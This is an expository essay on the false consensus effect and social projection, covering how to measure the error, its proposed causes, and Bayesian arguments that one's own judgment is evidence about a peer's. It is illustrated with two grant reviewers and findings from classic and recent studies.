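# Predicting Other Evaluators from One's Own Judgment: False Consensus, Projection and When the Default Is Sound

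## What it means to predict a peer's judgment from one's own

People often have to guess how someone else will judge a case. An editor may wonder what a referee will think of a manuscript, or a lawyer may wonder how a different judge would rule. Most people start from their own verdict and assume the other person's will be similar. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, trace research on this habit back to 1931, when Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating also expected more of their fellow students to have cheated. By 1994, more than a hundred studies had found the same pattern. Many psychologists have treated it as a bias, though others argue on statistical grounds that one's own answer is good evidence about other people's.

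Two reviewers, Nora and Tomas, are scoring the same grant application out of ten. Nora gives it an 8, though applications to this scheme usually get about 6. She must then predict Tomas's score without seeing it. She could predict 8 because that is her own judgment, 6 because that is the usual score and Tomas may not share her enthusiasm, or something in between. Her task is to predict the score Tomas gives, even if that score is a poor judgment of the application. If she is sure he will overlook the proposal's best idea, she should predict a low score, however good she thinks the proposal is.

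Nora and Tomas are both evaluators, a term that covers anyone who judges a case, a work or a question, such as a reviewer, judge, underwriter, grader or voter. Nora's 8 is her own assessment, meaning the judgment she formed before learning what anyone else thought. If she had overheard Tomas complaining about the budget, her score might partly reflect his opinion, and a close match between their scores would show little about how well she can predict him from the application alone.

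When Nora uses her 8 to estimate his score, she is projecting. Projection can be unconscious, and it isn't always a mistake. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) defines it as a tendency to expect similarities between oneself and others. The paper's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, found that people project more onto members of their own group than onto outsiders, so Nora would probably project freely onto a fellow reviewer.

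Tomas is Nora's peer if he is roughly as competent as she is and has access to the same material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives a more detailed account, in which how well placed someone is to judge a question depends on ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, distractions and bias, among other things. Two people can differ on these and still be peers if the differences cancel out and both are equally likely to be right. In the entry's example of predicting a peer's view from one's own, someone who is very confident that the planet is warming, and who thinks a colleague is equally likely to judge the matter correctly, should be very confident that the colleague thinks so too.

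That inference depends heavily on the confidence. Equally competent evaluators agree much less often on harder questions. Two evaluators who each get yes-or-no questions right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will give the same answer to only 68% of them (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). A grant application has no answer key, so two reviewers can disagree about it without either making a mistake.

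An evaluator bias is one evaluator's steady tendency to lean in a particular direction. For example, Tomas might score everything a point lower than his colleagues do, or mark down any project that relies on interviews. If he gives a low score because he read the application late on a Friday, that is not a bias, since knowing it wouldn't help Nora predict his next score. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and found that adjusting for each reviewer's overall leniency or severity reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. That is an average over nearly 4,000 reviewers, so a particular reviewer with a known quirk could still be an exception.

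### Shares, single answers and scores

Most studies of projection ask participants to estimate a share of a population. In *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), which gave the effect its name, Ross, Greene and House had students read short stories that ended in a choice and then estimate what percentage of their peers would pick each option.

Nora is predicting how one person will judge, which is closely related to predicting how reviewers in general will judge. If 70% of reviewers would fund an application, the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer would fund it is also 70%. But people don't treat the two questions as the same. In *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, Critcher and Dunning (2013) told 91 Yale undergraduates about a large survey of academic honesty. Some of the students estimated what percentage of those surveyed had been honest, and their average answer was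 48%. The others estimated the chance that one randomly selected student, with the initials LB, had been honest, and they put it at 62%. Critcher and Dunning attribute the difference to people thinking about conscience when they picture an individual and about social pressure when they picture a crowd. Tomas is also not a randomly chosen reviewer. Nora may have sat on panels with him for years, and what she knows of his tastes should move her forecast away from the figure for reviewers in general.

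When Tomas gives a score out of ten instead of a yes or no, Nora's forecast can be wrong by a larger or smaller amount. If she predicts 8 and he gives 7, she misses by one point. Over many applications, we can measure how large her misses are and whether she tends to guess too high or too low. She might come within a point of Tomas every time and still guess too high every time.

### Two ways of measuring the error

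Suppose 70% of a large group of reviewers think a certain kind of study deserves funding. Those who hold this view estimate, on average, that 60% of the group shares it. Those who reject it estimate 45%, so they expect 55% of the group to agree with them.

The false consensus effect is the gap between the two camps' estimates of the same quantity, here 60 minus 45, or 15 points. Ross and colleagues described the effect as relative. A man who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he shows the effect if he thinks doing so is less odd than other people think it is. The calculation doesn't use the true share, which here was 70%.

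The agreement error is the percentage of people a person expects to agree with them, minus the percentage who actually do.

| | Hold the view (70%) | Reject the view (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share holding it | 60% | 45% |
| Share they expect to agree with them | 60% | 55% |
| Share who do agree with them | 70% | 30% |
| Agreement error | −10 points | +25 points |

So a false consensus effect can occur even when most people underrate the support for their own views, as they do in this group. The group's numbers are close to those from a real study. Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's", and 70% agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 60.8% would agree, while those who refused estimated 43.3%.

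The false consensus gap is the sum of the two camps' agreement errors. If *p* is the true share, *a* the holders' estimate of it and *b* the rejecters' estimate, then the holders' error is *a* − *p* and the rejecters' is (1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*), or *p* − *b*. Their sum is *a* − *b*, which is the gap (in the example, −10 + 25 = 15). A positive gap therefore means that at least one camp overstates its support, but it doesn't show which one or whether both do. Averaging the errors can also mislead. In the example, weighting them by camp size gives an overstatement of half a point, which could suggest that the group judges its own support rather well, even though holders understate theirs by 10 points and rejecters overstate theirs by 25.

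How much an error matters also depends on the task. Suppose 70% of reviewers are in favour and the task is to guess the view of one reviewer picked at random. A holder who believes the share is 60% will guess "in favour" and be right 70% of the time, as often as someone who knew the true figure. A rejecter who believes the share is 45% will guess "against" and be right 30% of the time.

Researchers have not always kept the two measures apart. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, observe that most studies compare the two camps' estimates with each other, while at least one influential paper compared people's estimates with the true population values. In their own experiment, with 104 participants, the sign of the gap between the camps depended on how a question about lacking money for food in the past year was worded. The gap was negative when people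 who had gone short estimated how many others had, and positive when they estimated how many had not. Galesic and colleagues suggest that people recall only some of the relevant acquaintances and so underestimate whichever group the question names.

Krueger and Clement point out that if two camps give different estimates, at least one estimate is wrong, but neither camp need have reasoned badly, because each person's own answer is evidence that people in the other camp lack. They reserve the term "truly false consensus effect" for projection beyond what the evidence warrants, which they detect by checking whether a person's estimation errors lean toward that person's own answers.

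### False uniqueness and pluralistic ignorance

The 70% in the example show false uniqueness: they underestimate how many people share their view. Galesic and colleagues instead use the term for a negative gap between the camps, and many psychologists use it for the belief that one is better than the average person at something, such as driving. Measured by agreement error, one camp can show false uniqueness while the group as a whole shows a false consensus effect, as in the table. False uniqueness can also differ between groups. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Liberals Aren't Like the Rest, or So They Think*, reported research in which liberals thought they were more different from other liberals than they were, even in their taste in coffee, while conservatives thought they were more similar to other conservatives than they were. The liberals also expressed a stronger wish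 to be unique.

Pluralistic ignorance is a group's mistake about its own views. In the classic form, people privately reject a norm that they believe the others accept. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, retells a finding from Katz's student survey that most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out because those in favour thought they were outnumbered. Miller defines pluralistic ignorance as a difference between the group's average estimate and the truth, and the false consensus effect as a positive correlation between people's own views and the views they attribute to others. The 70% example has some of each. The average estimate over the whole group is 55.5%, which is 14.5 points too low, but the example falls short of the classic form because the holders still know that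 they are the majority.

American opinion on climate policy is an example of both. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119 adults about four policies, each of which 66% to 80% of Americans supported. On average, respondents guessed 37% to 43%. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, as a false consensus effect would produce if party is a rough stand-in for a person's own view. But both parties underestimated support for every policy by roughly 20 points or more, which is a larger error than the gap between them. Although an opponent would have been wrong to assume that most people agreed with her, a supporter would have been right, in line with Krueger's (2002) argument that projection reduces both false uniqueness and pluralistic ignorance.

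No fixed correction will work for a shared misperception, because its direction varies from place to place. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports a test in 11 countries. In seven, people underestimated the share of their compatriots who believe climate change is mainly human-caused. In the other four, they overestimated it, by 17 points in China.

### Prior, regression and reliability

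Before Nora opened the application, she expected Tomas to give it about a 6, like most of the others. Statisticians call such a starting belief a prior. After reading the application, she gave it an 8, which is evidence that it is better than usual, so she should raise her forecast of Tomas's score. How much she should raise it depends on how firm her prior was and how strongly her scores correlate with his.

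When Nora gives an application an 8, she should rarely predict that Tomas will too. Part of her score reflects the application's quality, which Tomas will also see. Part reflects Nora, who may like the topic or have been in a generous mood, and that part doesn't carry over to him. Since middling applications are more common than excellent ones, the applications she scores at 8 will include more that she overrated than underrated, so Tomas's scores for them will tend to average between 6 and 8. This is regression toward the average, and it also means that his scores for applications she gives a 3 will tend to average above 3. These are averages over many applications, and Tomas may still give this particular application a 9.

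The strength of the pull depends on inter-rater reliability, the correlation between two evaluators' scores for the same set of cases. At zero, Nora's score is no guide to Tomas's, while at one, his scores rise and fall exactly in step with hers, although he may still score every case a point lower. Hesselberg and colleagues used a closely related measure that also counts steady differences in strictness as disagreement. They found values between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviews that an application typically received.

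Low reliability does not always lead to large forecasting errors. The Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, had the lowest reliability but also the smallest average disagreement, about half a point on a seven-point scale, because its reviewers' scores were bunched closely. When scores are bunched, a reviewer who forecast the scheme's average for every application would seldom be far off, but her forecasts would not distinguish strong proposals from weak ones.

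## The false consensus experiments and what causes the effect

On May 10, 1926, Syracuse University dismissed classes for two hours so that students could fill in a questionnaire about college life. Katz and Allport, in *Students' Attitudes* (1931), report that 4,248 students took part. To encourage honest answers, they had students respond only with check marks, without names or handwriting. A surprising number admitted to cribbing, or cheating on academic work, and those who did were more likely to expect others to cheat.

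Katz and Allport suggested that people support their own attitudes by believing, or persuading themselves, that most of their group shares them. They thought this happened most easily where people know least about what others feel and think. They also suspected that influence runs the other way, so that a student who believes everyone cheats finds it easier to cheat. Their survey recorded each student's conduct and beliefs at the same time, so it could not show which influenced the other, and they called their interpretations "somewhat hypothetical".

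### Four studies at Stanford

Ross and colleagues set out to show that the pattern was general. In their first study, 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four stories. In one, a shopper praises her supermarket to a man who then reveals that a crew has filmed her and asks her to sign a release so that the supermarket can use the film in a commercial. The other stories offered a choice between writing a term paper alone or in a group of three, between paying a $20 speeding fine or contesting it in court, and between voting for or against more money for space exploration. Students estimated their peers' choices first, then stated their own. In every story, the students who chose an option thought it more popular than the other students did. The gap ranged from 9 percentage points for the space vote to 21.5 for the term paper, and averaged 17.

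To test whether the effect extended beyond invented stories, the researchers gave 80 students a list of 35 either-or descriptions, such as shy or not shy. The students placed themselves in a category for each and estimated what percentage of "college students in general" belonged in each category. One item, on President Nixon's removal from office, became unusable during the study. For 32 of the other 34, students who put themselves in a category thought it more common than other students did. Many of the differences were small, though, and only 17 were statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level. Some of the largest differences were on predictions. For example, students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of students would agree, while the rest estimated 35%. None of the differences was significant for everyday activities, such as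 playing tennis once a week.

People do not always act as they say they would, so Ross and colleagues tested both hypothetical and real choices. They asked 104 students to imagine an experimenter making the sandwich-board request, with a sign that read "Eat at Joe's" in one version and "Repent" in the other. Those who said they would agree estimated that 61% of their peers would too, while those who said they would refuse estimated that 30% would agree. The researchers then actually made the request to another 80 students, who would get their credit for taking part either way, and 48 agreed. Averaged over the two signs, those who agreed estimated that 62% of their peers would agree, and those who refused estimated 33%. The gap was about as wide as in the hypothetical version, and in both versions each group thought most of their peers would choose as they had.

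The students chose whether to wear the board, so the experiment cannot show whether their choices influenced their estimates of what others would do or the other way round. A student who expects everyone else to refuse may refuse in order to fit in. Ross and colleagues accepted this possibility but pointed out that fitting in meant either walking awkwardly across campus or disappointing the experimenter.

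### Reading character into other people's choices

Ross and colleagues also measured how much people think a choice reveals about the person who makes it. Students rated people who had chosen each option on traits such as shyness and cooperativeness. Each scale ran from −50 to +50, and zero meant that the rater had no reason to think the person differed from the average. The researchers added up the ratings' distances from zero, so a high total meant that the rater had drawn strong, confident conclusions about the person's character.

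In the real sandwich-board study, each student rated two invented people, each described as an earlier participant with a short list of likes and dislikes. One had supposedly agreed to wear the board and the other had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed (a total of 140 out of a possible 400) than about the person who refused (107). Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both (120 and 125). The four stories gave a less consistent result, with a clear effect in two and a weak one in the others.

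These judgments of character were mostly related to the estimates of how common each choice was. When Ross and colleagues adjusted for the estimates, a student's own choice made no further significant difference to the ratings, except in the supermarket and term paper stories. The most likely explanation is that people think an unfamiliar choice is rare and then look for something in the person to account for it.

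This can distort forecasts of a peer's later judgments. Suppose Nora believes that nearly every reviewer would fund an application, and Tomas turns it down. She will probably decide that he is harsh or narrow-minded, and she may lower her forecasts of his later scores. If half of all reviewers would in fact have turned it down, she has learned very little about him from his verdict, and he may not have the bias she attributes to him.

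### How large the effect is

In 1985, Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the effect from 23 studies. The average effect size was a correlation of 0.31, according to *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018). At that size, people's own answers account for about a tenth of the variation in their estimates. According to *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári), the size of the effect also varied with the number of choices participants had to make and the order of the questions, and it tends to be larger when participants give their estimate before making their choice.

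Klein and colleagues repeated 28 published findings with thousands of participants each, including two that used stories from the 1977 paper. In the supermarket story, with 7,205 participants, those who would sign the release estimated that 69% of people would sign, while those who would not sign estimated 43%. In the speeding story, with 7,827 participants, those who would pay the fine estimated that 72% of people would pay, while those who would not pay estimated 49%. Both gaps were wider than in the original study. Several other effects shrank almost to zero, including the claim that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully.

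Ross and colleagues' first study also shows how far off each group's estimates were. The table compares the share of students who chose each option with the share those students expected to choose it. Each actual share comes from only 80 students, so it is a rough guide to what Stanford students in general would have chosen.

| Story | Smaller camp: actual share | Smaller camp: share they expected | Larger camp: actual share | Larger camp: share they expected |
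|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket commercial | 34% | 43% | 66% | 76% |
| Term paper | 20% | 54% | 80% | 67% |
| Speeding fine | 46% | 72% | 54% | 48% |
| Space vote | 40% | 48% | 60% | 61% |

On average, the smaller camps overestimated their support by 19 percentage points, while the larger camps underestimated theirs by 2. In another example, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 30% of a sample of college students believed that aliens with technology exist, and those students thought about 60% of their peers agreed.

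Uncertainty and projection together could produce this asymmetry. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle, which raises a minority's estimate of its own support and lowers a majority's. Projection raises both. If the true split is 20 to 80, uncertainty pulls each guess 15 points toward the middle, and projection adds 10 points, the minority will expect 45% support, which is 25 points too high, and the majority will expect 75%, which is 5 points too low. Projection therefore causes the largest errors in forecasting a peer when the forecaster holds an unusual view and doesn't know that it is unusual.

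Nisbett and Kunda (1985), in *Perception of Social Distributions*, tested whether people are as badly informed about one another as gaps of 20 or 30 points can suggest. They asked 103 University of Michigan students how often they did 17 things, from playing tennis to getting drunk, on a ten-point scale from "never" to "daily". The same students then estimated how 100 of their fellow students would be spread across the scale. Another 120 students did the same for 21 attitudes. Students who did something often tended to think that others did too, but the correlation between their own position and their estimate of the average was only 0.28 for habits and 0.32 for attitudes.

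The students would have done worse if they had assumed that the average student was like them. For habits, their own position was 1.95 points from the true average, while their estimate was 0.95 points from it. For attitudes, the distances were 1.17 and 0.80. The students must have used some knowledge of other students. Even so, Nisbett and Kunda calculated that a random sample of two to four students would have been as accurate as a typical participant. They concluded that one's own position is a useful guide when one knows nothing else, since most students were not far from most others.

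Experience does not seem to remove the effect. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira of lobbyists, journalists and other unelected members of the political elite, whose perceptions of public opinion leaned toward their own views.

### Starting from oneself and adjusting too little

Although some gap would appear even among people who reasoned perfectly, psychologists have proposed several causes that would widen it.

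In 2004, Nicholas Epley and colleagues argued that people work out someone else's view by starting from their own and adjusting it until they reach an answer that seems plausible, so they usually stop too soon. For example, Nora might think Tomas could plausibly give any score from 6.5 to 7.5. If she starts from her own 8 and works downward, she will stop at 7.5. If she starts from the usual score of 6 and works upward, she will stop at 6.5. To test this, Epley and colleagues varied how much effort people could put into adjusting. Participants relied more on their own perspective under time pressure, and less when they could earn money for accuracy.

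Nisbett and Kunda also thought their students had probably used their own position as a starting point. But the students were fairly good at judging how widely other people's positions were spread, and a person's own position gives no information about that. So they must also have used what they remembered about particular people and what they knew about the kind of question, such as how left-wing and right-wing students would split on defense spending.

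The order of the questions is a harder test of the anchoring account. If people start from their own answer, stating it just beforehand should make it a stronger starting point and widen the gap. Mullen and colleagues found the opposite. Nisbett and Kunda's results were mixed. When students answered for themselves first, the correlation was higher for attitudes (0.34 against 0.28) but lower for habits (0.23 against 0.34). The anchoring account could still be right if people think of their own answer whether or not anyone asks for it, but then the order of the questions can't test it.

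Nora can counter the tendency by making the forecast twice, once working down from her own score and once working up from the usual one, and comparing the answers. If they are 7.5 and 6.5, a forecast of 7 removes most of the effect of her starting point. She should also avoid rushing the forecast. Neither step measures how closely her scores track Tomas's, which she still needs to know to decide how far to move from her 8.

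### Understanding the question differently

Nora and Tomas may be answering different questions without realizing it. Suppose the form asks whether a project is "innovative". Nora takes this to mean that the method is new, and Tomas takes it to mean that nobody has studied the topic before. If a project applies a new method to an old topic, Nora will rate it as innovative and Tomas won't. When she forecasts his score, she may correctly predict how he would judge the newness of the method, but he will be judging the newness of the topic.

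Ross and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 1977. Readers of the supermarket story had to imagine details it left out, such as the interviewer and the setting. A reader who imagined a friendly interviewer would be more willing to sign and would expect others to sign too, while a reader who imagined a pushy one would refuse and expect others to refuse. Students facing the real sandwich board may likewise have worried mostly about ridicule or mostly about letting the experimenter down, and the stronger worry would have affected both their decision and their estimate of other people's.

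Thomas Gilovich tested the idea in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990). He first compared questions and found larger gaps on those that left more room for interpretation. But vague questions may differ from precise ones in other ways, such as how strongly people feel about them. So he then asked some people a general version of a question and others a specific version, and the general version produced the larger gap.

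Gilovich also found that people who made different choices had understood the options differently, in ways that fitted what they had chosen. When he led people to understand the options in the same way, they tended to choose the same option, which suggests that the interpretation shapes the choice rather than only justifying it afterward.

The descriptions in the 1977 study fit this account fairly well. Supporters of women's liberation estimated that 57% of students supported it, while other students estimated 33%, and people can easily disagree about what counts as support. Giving blood once a year is much less ambiguous, and the corresponding estimates were 23% and 21%. But some of the widest gaps were for predictions about fairly definite events, such as the appointment of a woman to the Supreme Court. Students disagreed about the future in those cases, and the meaning of the words can't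 have been the main reason.

Clarifying the question is the simplest remedy to apply. If Nora and Tomas agree in advance that "innovative" means a new method, they remove one source of false agreement. If they can't talk, Nora can still ask herself what else the word might mean and how Tomas would probably interpret it. This differs from trying harder to imagine his opinion of the application, because it changes which question she imagines him answering.

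### Knowing mostly similar people

Most people spend their time with others who share their background, interests and opinions. Their estimates of what people in general think will therefore lean toward their own views, even if they remember their friends' opinions accurately and reason sensibly from them.

Galesic and colleagues asked participants about the population of the United States and about their own social circles, defined as the adults they had met face to face at least twice that year. Participants with a given characteristic reported more people with that characteristic in their circles than other participants did. This difference had a correlation of 0.89 with the false consensus gap in the population estimates.

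They then built their suggestion about incomplete recall into a simple model, in which people estimate a share of the population from the members of their social circle they can remember. Suppose that 60% of a typical supporter's circle and 40% of a typical opponent's circle support a policy, and that everyone recalls only 80% of whichever group the question asks about.

If researchers ask what percentage are supporters, supporters will say 48% and opponents 32%, a gap of 16 points. If each camp estimates its own size instead, both will say 48%. The opponents' answer implies that 52% are supporters, so the gap is −4 points, which looks like false uniqueness. If researchers ask for both percentages and require them to add up to 100, people forget equal proportions of each group and the errors cancel. Supporters will then say 60% and opponents 40%, so the gap is the full 20 points between their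 circles.

With similar assumptions, Galesic and colleagues' simulations reproduced the pattern they had found in their survey. The model leaves out, among other things, how often people see each member of their circle. It also assumes that people's reports about their circles are accurate. Someone who has never discussed religion with a colleague may assume that the colleague shares her beliefs. If so, the high correlation would partly reflect projection onto friends.

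Experiments that control what people see avoid this problem. Zubrod and colleagues describe one by Luzsa and Mayr (2021), who showed people news feeds that agreed with their attitudes. The participants then overestimated public support for their views, especially when the posts had many "likes". Participants who were very interested in the topic were more skeptical of such signals. So a biased sample can produce the error by itself, at least for a while and on topics that people don't follow closely.

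Nora needs information from outside her circle, such as the scheme's past scores or the opinions of reviewers in other fields, because thinking harder will not correct a biased sample. If she asks only colleagues who trained where she did, their agreement could make her more confident without telling her much about Tomas.

### Finding more reasons for the preferred option

According to Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, people judge the probability of one possibility by weighing the evidence that comes to mind for it against the evidence that comes to mind for the alternatives. The judged probability of *A* is *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)), where *s* is the strength of that evidence, called support, and *B* stands for the alternatives. People also tend to give a group of possibilities less support when someone describes it as a single item than when someone lists its members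 separately.

*Support Models of Social Projection* applies this to guesses about other people's preferences. People can think of more evidence for the option they like, and they discount the options they like less, particularly when a question lumps those options together. If the second tendency contributes to projection, listing the disliked options separately should reduce it. It did so substantially, both for options people wanted and for options they wanted to avoid.

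Suppose Nora is one of several reviewers who must each name the best of four applications, and she prefers application A. She is asked what share of the panel will choose A and what share will choose another one. The support that comes to mind might be 6 for A and 5 for "another one", so she predicts that 6/11, or 55%, will choose A. When she considers the other three separately, she notices merits she had passed over and finds support of 3 for each, so her estimate falls to 6/15, or 40%. She has learned nothing new about the applications or the panel, and her estimate changed only because the alternatives were described differently.

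A yes-or-no decision has only one alternative, so Nora has no other options to list. She could instead list the separate reasons Tomas might reject an application, such as the budget, the sample size or the timetable. This extends the experiments, which split up options rather than reasons, but it would counter the same tendency to treat the side she disagrees with as a single vague possibility.

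### Wanting to be normal

People may also project because they want their choices to seem normal. If most people would do the same, a choice looks like a sensible response to the circumstances rather than a sign of something embarrassing about the person who made it. Katz and Allport gave this kind of explanation. A student who had cheated, for example, might take comfort in thinking that everyone does.

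If people project to make a good impression, they should do so more after announcing their choice, when they have something to justify. Mullen and colleagues found no evidence of this. The Syracuse students also had no reputation to protect, since they answered anonymously. These results count against the idea that people adjust their estimates to impress others, but people may still do so to reassure themselves.

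Self-reassurance is difficult to test because it can push an estimate in either direction. A person may want to believe that her failings are common and her virtues are rare. According to Galesic and colleagues, Suls and Wan proposed in 1987 that false uniqueness could raise self-esteem when the trait is desirable, but the evidence was inconsistent. Of the causes discussed here, self-reassurance has the weakest experimental support as a general explanation, though it may matter for conduct that people are ashamed of.

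An evaluator who treats disagreement as a threat may also overestimate agreement. If Nora thinks that forecasting a 5 from Tomas means admitting her 8 was wrong, she has a reason to forecast something higher. Panels can reduce this pressure by collecting forecasts privately and keeping them separate from the scores, so that a reviewer can predict strong disagreement and still stand by her own judgment.

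### When the criteria are vague

Grant schemes, literary prizes and courts often use criteria such as "excellent", "original" or "reasonable", which people can interpret differently. These differences in interpretation are probably the main cause of false consensus in such settings. The most direct evidence is Gilovich's comparison of general and specific wording, because he varied how vague the question was and the size of the effect changed with it. Most experiments on the other causes tested one cause at a time, so they cannot rank the causes precisely.

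Vague words are also a problem because people don't notice the vagueness. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, point out that everyone agrees a table is furniture, while people disagree about whether a lamp is. They asked laypeople and judges about similarly unclear cases in insurance contracts, such as whether a person hurt by sandblasting equipment had suffered an injury from "pollution". The laypeople disagreed among themselves and overestimated how many people shared their answers, and so did the judges, despite their legal training. A judge who believes her reading of a word is the ordinary one may see no need to look for evidence of what the parties meant.

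Two of the other causes can make a difference in interpretation harder to detect. People who trained together tend to understand a word in the same way, so when Nora checks her reading of "innovative" with a close colleague, his agreement may only show that they had the same teachers. A vague criterion also makes it easier for her to justify the score she already prefers, since she can choose the meaning that most favors the application. Starting from her own judgment and adjusting too little is a problem with both precise and vague criteria, but a precise criterion gives her something definite to adjust toward, such as a published threshold or a count.

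When a criterion is vague, Nora should consider what Tomas thinks the word means before she considers what he thinks of the application. She will learn more from his scores on borderline cases than from his scores on obvious ones, for the same reason that asking people about lamps reveals more than asking them about tables. Even if they have agreed about every strong application and every hopeless one, they may disagree about one that combines a new method with an old topic.

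## Why one's own answer is evidence about other people's

Psychologists in the 1980s generally assumed that people rely too heavily on their own attitudes when they predict other people's. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested this by calculating whether participants would have predicted better if they had given their own attitudes more or less weight. Two years later the psychologist Robyn Dawes challenged the assumption on statistical grounds, arguing that someone who knows little about a group should raise her estimate of how common an answer is if it is also her own.

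Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restates the argument with a bag of red and blue chips. Two people must estimate what share of the chips are blue. One draws a blue chip and the other draws a red one, and neither sees the other's chip. They should give different estimates because they have different evidence. If they gave the same estimate, they would have learned nothing from one draw. By the same reasoning, they would learn nothing from a second draw, or even from 100,000.

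A person's own answer is evidence about other people's answers, much as a chip she drew is evidence about the rest of the chips. She didn't draw herself at random, but Dawes argued that a Stanford student has no reason to think her own choice is more or less informative about Stanford students than the previous participant's. If learning that participant's choice would change her estimate of how other students chose, her own choice should change it too.

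### One blue chip

Krueger and Clement work through the simplest case. An urn holds 100 chips, each red or blue, and all 101 possible mixtures, from no blue chips to 100, are equally likely. Before anyone draws, the chance of a blue chip is 50%, since every mostly blue mixture has a mostly red counterpart.

Now someone draws a blue chip. A mostly blue urn is more likely to produce one, so the mostly blue mixtures become more probable. By Bayes's rule, each mixture's new probability is its old probability times its share of blue chips, divided by 0.5, the overall chance of drawing blue. The probability of the mixture with 80 blue chips rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158, the probability of the mixture with 20 falls to 0.0040, and the probability of the all-red urn drops to zero.

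The chance that another chip will be blue is the sum of each mixture's new probability multiplied by its share of blue chips, which comes to 67%. By the same reasoning, someone who drew a red chip should put the chance of blue at 33%.

For large urns, a shortcut is to take *n* draws, count the *k* that were blue, and use (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the estimate. If every draw is blue, the estimate starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one chip, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three. The first chip moves it by 17 points, the second by 8 and the third by 5, so the first observation is more informative than any later one.

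### How wide the gap should be

People usually know more about a real question than about the urn. Nora has sat on panels before and knows something about which applications reviewers like. Her prior can be expressed as if she had already observed *a* people who held the view in question and *b* who did not. Before considering her own opinion, she would estimate that a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of people hold the view. Her own opinion then counts as one more observation.

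- If she holds the view, her estimate should be (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1).
- If she does not, it should be *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1).
- The gap between the two is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

In the urn example, *a* and *b* are both 1, as if the person had already seen one blue chip and one red.

| Prior | Holder's estimate | Non-holder's estimate | Warranted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
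| *a* = 5, *b* = 5 | 55% | 45% | 9 points |
| *a* = 7, *b* = 3 | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| *a* = 50, *b* = 50 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point |

The gap depends on how many earlier observations people have, regardless of how they split. With ten observations, the gap is 9 points whether they split evenly or seven to three.

In Ross and colleagues' sandwich-board studies, students who agreed to wear the board and students who refused differed by about 30 points in their estimates of how many peers would agree. A gap that size is correct if what they already knew about how their peers respond to such requests was worth between two and three observations. This seems possible, since few of them can have seen anyone receive a request like that. The same studies found a gap of only 2 points for giving blood once a year, which fits prior knowledge worth about 49 observations. People probably know more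 about how common blood donation is.

But the formula can match almost any gap if one is free to choose the prior. A gap of 30 points is reasonable for someone who knows almost nothing about other people's choices, but far too wide for someone who has watched 20 other students decide. To show that people project too much, researchers have to know or control what other information those people have. Experiments that did so have mostly found more projection than the evidence warranted.

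Suppose Nora tastes an unfamiliar fruit and believes that either 90% of people like it or only 10% do, with equal probability. If she likes it, the 90% figure is now nine times as likely as the 10% figure, so she should estimate that 82% of people like it (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If she dislikes it, she should estimate 18%, a gap of 64 points. If the two possibilities were 55% and 45%, the gap would be one point. In general, the warranted gap equals the variance of the share under her initial beliefs, divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is her estimate before she considers her own answer. One's own taste is therefore strong evidence when people are likely to be nearly unanimous but one doesn't know in which direction.

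### A group of three

Many of Dawes's colleagues accepted the argument only after he gave them an example with a small group. Three people each agree or disagree with two statements. One agrees with the first statement and two agree with the second, so the shares agreeing are 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose each person knows these two shares but doesn't know which belongs to which statement.

Someone who ignores her own answers has to estimate 1/2 for both statements and will be off by 1/6 each time. If she uses her answers and agrees with a statement, the odds are two to one that it is the popular one, so she should estimate 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9. If she disagrees, she should estimate 4/9. Over all three people and both statements, using one's own answers lowers the average squared error from 1/36 to 2/81, or about 11%.

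Projection does not reduce everyone's errors. In Dawes's example, two of the three people side with the majority on both statements, and their errors shrink from 1/6 to 1/9. The third is in the minority both times, and their errors grow to 2/9. Projection is still the best policy for all three, since none of them can tell in advance who will be in the minority.

The errors also cancel. Among the yes answers, one person overestimates agreement by 2/9 and two underestimate it by 1/9 each, and the no answers balance in the same way. So when people project by the right amount, those who answer yes and those who answer no give different estimates, but on average people do not overestimate agreement with their own answers. Krueger and Clement therefore look for average overestimation when they test for a truly false consensus effect.

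Dawes's colleagues accepted the example but said it worked only because each person made up a third of the group and so helped to determine the result. He pointed out that the calculation doesn't depend on group size. With the same two possible shares in a population of three million, the best estimates are still 5/9 and 4/9. He thought his colleagues rejected the inference because they were looking for a causal story and couldn't find one.

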